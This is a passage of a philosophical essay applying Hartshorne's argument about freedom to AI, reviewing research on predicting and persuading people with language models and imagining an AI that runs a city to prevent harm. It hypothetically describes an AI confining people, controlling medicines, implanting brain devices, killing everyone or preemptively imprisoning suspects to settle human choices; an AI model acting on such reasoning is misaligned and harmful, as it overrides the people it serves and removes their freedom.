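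It is harder to say whether the AI itself decides anything, but Hartshorne's argument applies either way. He would probably have called a computer a crowd of molecules, like a chess piece, but he denied that even a "set of individuals" could fully determine what an individual does, and a computer is at least that. So if he was right about people, no computer could fully determine what they do.

The theological objections to premise 3, that only one agent can make a particular decision, rely on attributes that only God has. Bañez thought God could settle Peter's choice and still leave it free, because God causes the freedom as well as the choice. An AI would be one more creature, and it would not keep Peter in existence from moment to moment. Molina's God knew what every possible person would freely do before creating anyone, while an AI would have to infer this from evidence. So someone could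 reject Hartshorne's argument about God and accept it about AI. Compatibilists are the main exception, because they think earlier causes can settle a free decision, and those causes could include a machine.

If people have libertarian freedom, no AI could make Peter freely order the fish, though this limit protects him from very little. Greater intelligence would not help the AI do it, just as it would not help a mathematician find the largest prime number.

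### What an AI could do that Hartshorne's God can't

Hartshorne's God influences every creature directly and sets the laws of nature, but does not act from any particular place in the world. An AI could not change a law of nature, and it could reach people only through things like screens, drugs and locked doors, so a woman living in a forest without a phone might escape its influence for years. But an AI could act from particular places, which Hartshorne thought was necessary for using brute force.

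Griffin asked why a God who could override human freedom did not do so. According to Basinger, one of Griffin's examples was that such a God could have converted Hitler or given him a heart attack in a split second. An AI might not have been able to convert Hitler, but it could have caused a heart attack if it had controlled his medicines.

This kind of power matters a great deal if, as Hartshorne thought, the past makes a decision possible without settling it. Preventing an act is then much easier than producing one. Peter can order fish only if the restaurant is open, the kitchen has fish, and he is alive and awake. An AI could stop him by removing any one of these conditions. To guarantee that he ordered fish, the AI would have to leave him no alternative, and on Hartshorne's view the decision would then not be his.

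The AI could still come very close to making Peter's decision for him. It could remove every food except the fish and lock him in. Peter could refuse to eat, but if a machine then fed him the fish through a tube, he would have consumed it without deciding to. Nobody would have made his decision for him, but that would be little comfort.

People in prison still make decisions. Hartshorne remarked that putting a man in prison does not force him to believe anything false or decide anything wrongly, though it takes away much of the richness and variety of his experience. Hartshorne's premises would all be true in a world where an AI kept every person on Earth in a separate, comfortable room and each of them still decided what to read, what to eat and when to sleep.

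An AI could also gain something like a monopoly by killing everyone, because no human decisions would be left. Animals and atoms would still make decisions, if Hartshorne was right about them.

Finally, an AI could leave Peter alive and end his freedom, perhaps with a device in his brain that settled what he wanted and chose. On Hartshorne's fuller view, each moment of Peter's experience would still settle something, but perhaps only how strongly he tasted the fish. The argument shows that an AI can't completely control a person who is free, but it doesn't rule out an AI ending that person's freedom.

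### How well can models predict people?

An AI might not need force to influence people. Joan improved her chances by asking Peter about Christmas in the morning, and an AI that knew millions of people well could time its requests in the same way. How much it could achieve depends on how predictable people are, which researchers have begun to measure with language models.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training and tested the new model, Centaur, on them. In all but one case, it predicted their choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments.

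The researchers gave the result as an average negative log-likelihood, a score on which lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 and the specialised models 0.56. As probabilities, these come to

e^−0.44 ≈ 64% and e^−0.56 ≈ 57%.

The geometric mean of the probabilities Centaur gave to the choices people actually made was about 64%. This is clearly better than 57%, but far from predicting with certainty what each person will do next.

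A larger model might not do much better on the same experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that size limits how well a model generalizes to new kinds of experiment, but not how well it predicts results in the kinds it was trained on. One possible explanation is that people's behaviour in these experiments is partly random.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, tested this with a game that 1,392 people had played. In each round, a player tries two slot machines on instruction and then makes either one free choice or six. A player with six choices has more reason to try the machine that looks worse, because she can use what she learns. People's first free choices are also more erratic when they have six. Neural networks that had information about who was playing predicted the first free choice about 82% of the time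 when it was the only one, and about 76% when five more would follow. The gap remained when the researchers used only each person's first game, and when they let the networks take earlier games into account. The researchers concluded that this kind of choice is substantially random.

Hartshorne would have welcomed the conclusion, but it doesn't establish what his argument needs. The networks' only inputs were the record of the game and the player's identity. If a computer shuffles cards using a hidden starting number, nobody who sees only the cards can predict the next shuffle, although the starting number fixes every shuffle. The players' brains might work similarly, and an AI that could measure them directly might predict much more. Even if the choices are random, that doesn't show that the players settled them.

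Other researchers have tried to predict what particular people will say. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also surveyed them. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 uses this material to predict each person's answers to further survey questions. Its predictions were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 79.5% of the time.

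That last figure is a useful comparison, but it isn't an absolute limit. If a woman says she is happy, then loses her job and says she isn't, an AI that knew about the job loss might predict both answers. The two-hour interviews and the surveys helped the model a good deal in predicting people's opinions, but they did not help it predict what people would do in games where they could share money with strangers or keep it. In those games, the model's average error was 0.29 with all the material and 0.27 with only basic facts such as age and sex. People's own answers two weeks later differed from their first answers by 0.21.

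Some results look better than they are because of how researchers define accuracy. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies. The twins scored 75% for accuracy, but this measured how close their answers were to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale would score 83%. Random answers scored 63%, and twins built only from demographic information did as well as the full ones. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others.

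In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) reached a correlation of 0.59 using data from a long-running German survey. They tested their twins on other questions from the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies. This may explain much of the difference between the two results. An AI trying to steer people through unfamiliar situations would face a task more like Peng and colleagues'.

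Basic facts about a person seem to help AI models very little in predicting what that person will choose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. Telling models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details, where these were known, made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant's choices. The researchers tested open models that were smaller than the best models now available.

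Groups are much easier to predict than individuals. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and the published results of experiments. It predicted individuals' answers and choices with an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with at most 41.8% for leading general models. When predicting which way an experiment would shift a whole group, it was right 90.5% of the time. Hartshorne would have expected roughly this, since he thought the outline of events was much more settled than the detail. A determinist can explain it too, because individual differences tend to cancel out in a large group whether or not anything is undetermined.

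People can easily make a choice unpredictable by tying it to a random physical event. A woman could choose her route home by whether a Geiger counter clicks in the next second. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, no AI could predict her route, however intelligent it was. But this protects only the choices she is willing to leave to chance. She is still going home, so an AI could meet her by waiting outside her house.

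### How far can an AI shift opinions?

An AI can also try to change what people want. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, in which 19 language models argued for political positions. Afterwards, people who had talked to a persuasive model agreed with its position an average of 9.4 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and method would raise agreement by 15.9 points.

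Fitting the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The models could persuade people without understanding them especially well, which affects how much an AI would need to know. They did best when they made many factual claims, and the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human experts, including world champion debaters. The AI shifted opinions by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. Extra coaching did not significantly improve the debaters. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to the AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

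An average shift of 14 points doesn't show how much any one person's rating changed. Suppose 100 people all rate a policy at 50. If each of them moves to 64, the average rises by 14 points. It also rises by 14 points if 28 of them move to 100 and the other 72 stay at 50. An experiment can't measure how much the conversation changed a particular woman's rating, because she can't both have the conversation and not have it. If her rating rises by 20 points, she might have raised it anyway after thinking about the question again. The average also doesn't show whether she could have resisted.

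Among people who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for groups of human persuaders. That would be enough to change the result of many votes. But an AI that needed one particular opponent to agree would still have failed slightly more than half the time.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, an average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. These were mostly single conversations of about 15 minutes, though, and an AI that people talked to every day could keep renewing its influence. On the other hand, the participants had volunteered for a paid study, and people can close a chat window unless the AI prevents them from leaving.

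### If only practical limits remain

If compatibilism is true, it is logically possible for an AI to settle every one of Peter's free choices by arranging for his own reasons to lead him to the option it had selected. The remaining limits would be practical ones of knowledge and computation.

These limits could still be severe. The AI would have to know a great deal about Peter's brain and about everyone who might talk to him, since Joan's remark about the smell could put him off the fish. Small errors also build up. If the AI could predict each of his choices with 90% accuracy, and its errors were independent, its chance of getting 20 choices in a row right would be 0.9^20, or about 12%.

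But an AI that acts inside the world doesn't have to predict everything. A driver can get from Leeds to York without knowing about every pothole, because she can correct the steering as she goes. In the same way, if Joan put Peter off the fish, the AI could have the waiter mention how fresh it was. It would need good predictions only for the next few moments, and a way to act on them in time.

Even in a determined world, an AI couldn't always tell someone correctly what he was going to do. Suppose there are only two dishes, fish and chicken, and the AI has to tell Peter which one he will order. If Peter always orders the other one, the AI can't announce a correct prediction, however much it knows. It could still write the correct prediction down and seal it in an envelope, or get him to order the fish by telling him he will order the chicken.

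Greater knowledge and faster computers would weaken most of these practical limits, but not the limit in Hartshorne's argument. That limit exists only if compatibilism is false or he was right about what deciding is.

### A city where no one harms anyone

Suppose an AI runs a city of a million people and aims to keep anyone there from harming anyone else. Suppose also that without its help, about 100 people a year would seriously injure somebody.

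The AI might start by talking to people. If it persuaded enough of them to halve the number of attacks, there would still be about 50 a year. If attacks happen independently, the average would have to fall to about one per century to give a 99% chance of a year without any, since e^−0.01 ≈ 0.99. Persuasion could therefore make the city much safer without coming close to guaranteeing a year free of attacks.

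It might instead try to identify the attackers in advance and lock them up. Suppose it correctly identified 99% of future attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, which is far more accurate than any model researchers have tested on individuals. It would lock up 99 attackers and 9,999 people who would have hurt nobody, and it would miss one attacker. To be surer of catching the last one, it would have to lock up even more harmless people.

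Attackers may also be harder to predict than most people because they are unusual. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people would. The models did better with people near the middle of the scale, and often placed people at the extremes too close to the middle. They were older models, such as GPT-4, but a newer model could also misjudge unusual people and still have a low average error, because most people are fairly average. And if people have libertarian freedom, perhaps nobody in January is definitely going to attack someone in June, and people are only more or less likely to.

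The AI would need much less foresight if it put a fast enough machine beside everyone. If Peter swung at the waiter, the machine would catch his arm. Peter would have made his own decision to hit the waiter, but the waiter would be unhurt. So an AI can sometimes leave a decision open and still guarantee the result, as long as it can step in before the decision takes effect.

Even so, the guarantee would stop Peter from carrying out his decision, and before long he would know it. People can't seriously decide to do what they know to be impossible, so after a few attempts Peter could decide only to wave his arm about. A guarantee that everyone knows about therefore gradually removes the choice as well as the ability to act on it.

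What people lose from a guarantee against harm depends on which choices it closes. Hartshorne wrote that without freedom there would be no risks and no opportunities, but closing one dangerous choice need not close many good ones. Most people would happily give up the ability to punch waiters, for example, and if their punches never landed, they could still marry, paint and argue about politics.

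The loss of freedom grows quickly if "harm" includes more than violence. Suppose a woman wants to leave her husband, and it will break his heart. To guarantee that she doesn't harm him, the AI would have to stop her from leaving or change him so that he didn't mind. Most people would care much more about losing either of these freedoms than about losing the freedom to throw a punch. To prevent every cruel remark, the AI would have to control what people said or heard.

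Some good results can't be guaranteed. Suppose the AI's goal is for the husband to forgive his wife freely, in the libertarian sense. It might choose a good moment and make forgiveness 99% likely, but it can't make forgiveness certain, because then he wouldn't be forgiving her freely.

So even a perfectly benevolent AI could not leave people real choices and also guarantee every outcome. The two conflict wherever someone's choice could spoil the outcome. Peter's choice between soup and fish endangers nobody, so the AI could leave it open without hindering its aim. But to guard more firmly against a harm that people can choose, it has to take away the choice, the power to carry it out, or some of the circumstances in which people would choose it.

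Responsibility for what happens in the city would then belong to more than one agent. Cobb, in *Amipotence Vs. Omnipotence*, points out that if God had all the power, Hitler's acts would be God's as much as Jesus's were. If an AI did not have all the power, not every act would be its own. If it let people carry knives and a man stabbed his neighbour to death, the stabbing would be the man's act, but the AI would share responsibility if it could have stopped him and did not. The man would be no less guilty, since two agents can both be fully to blame for the same death.

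The AI and the people of the city would share the credit for good results in the same way. If a machine is only a crowd of molecules, as Hartshorne would probably have said, the AI's share of the credit or blame would go to the people who built it and put it in charge.
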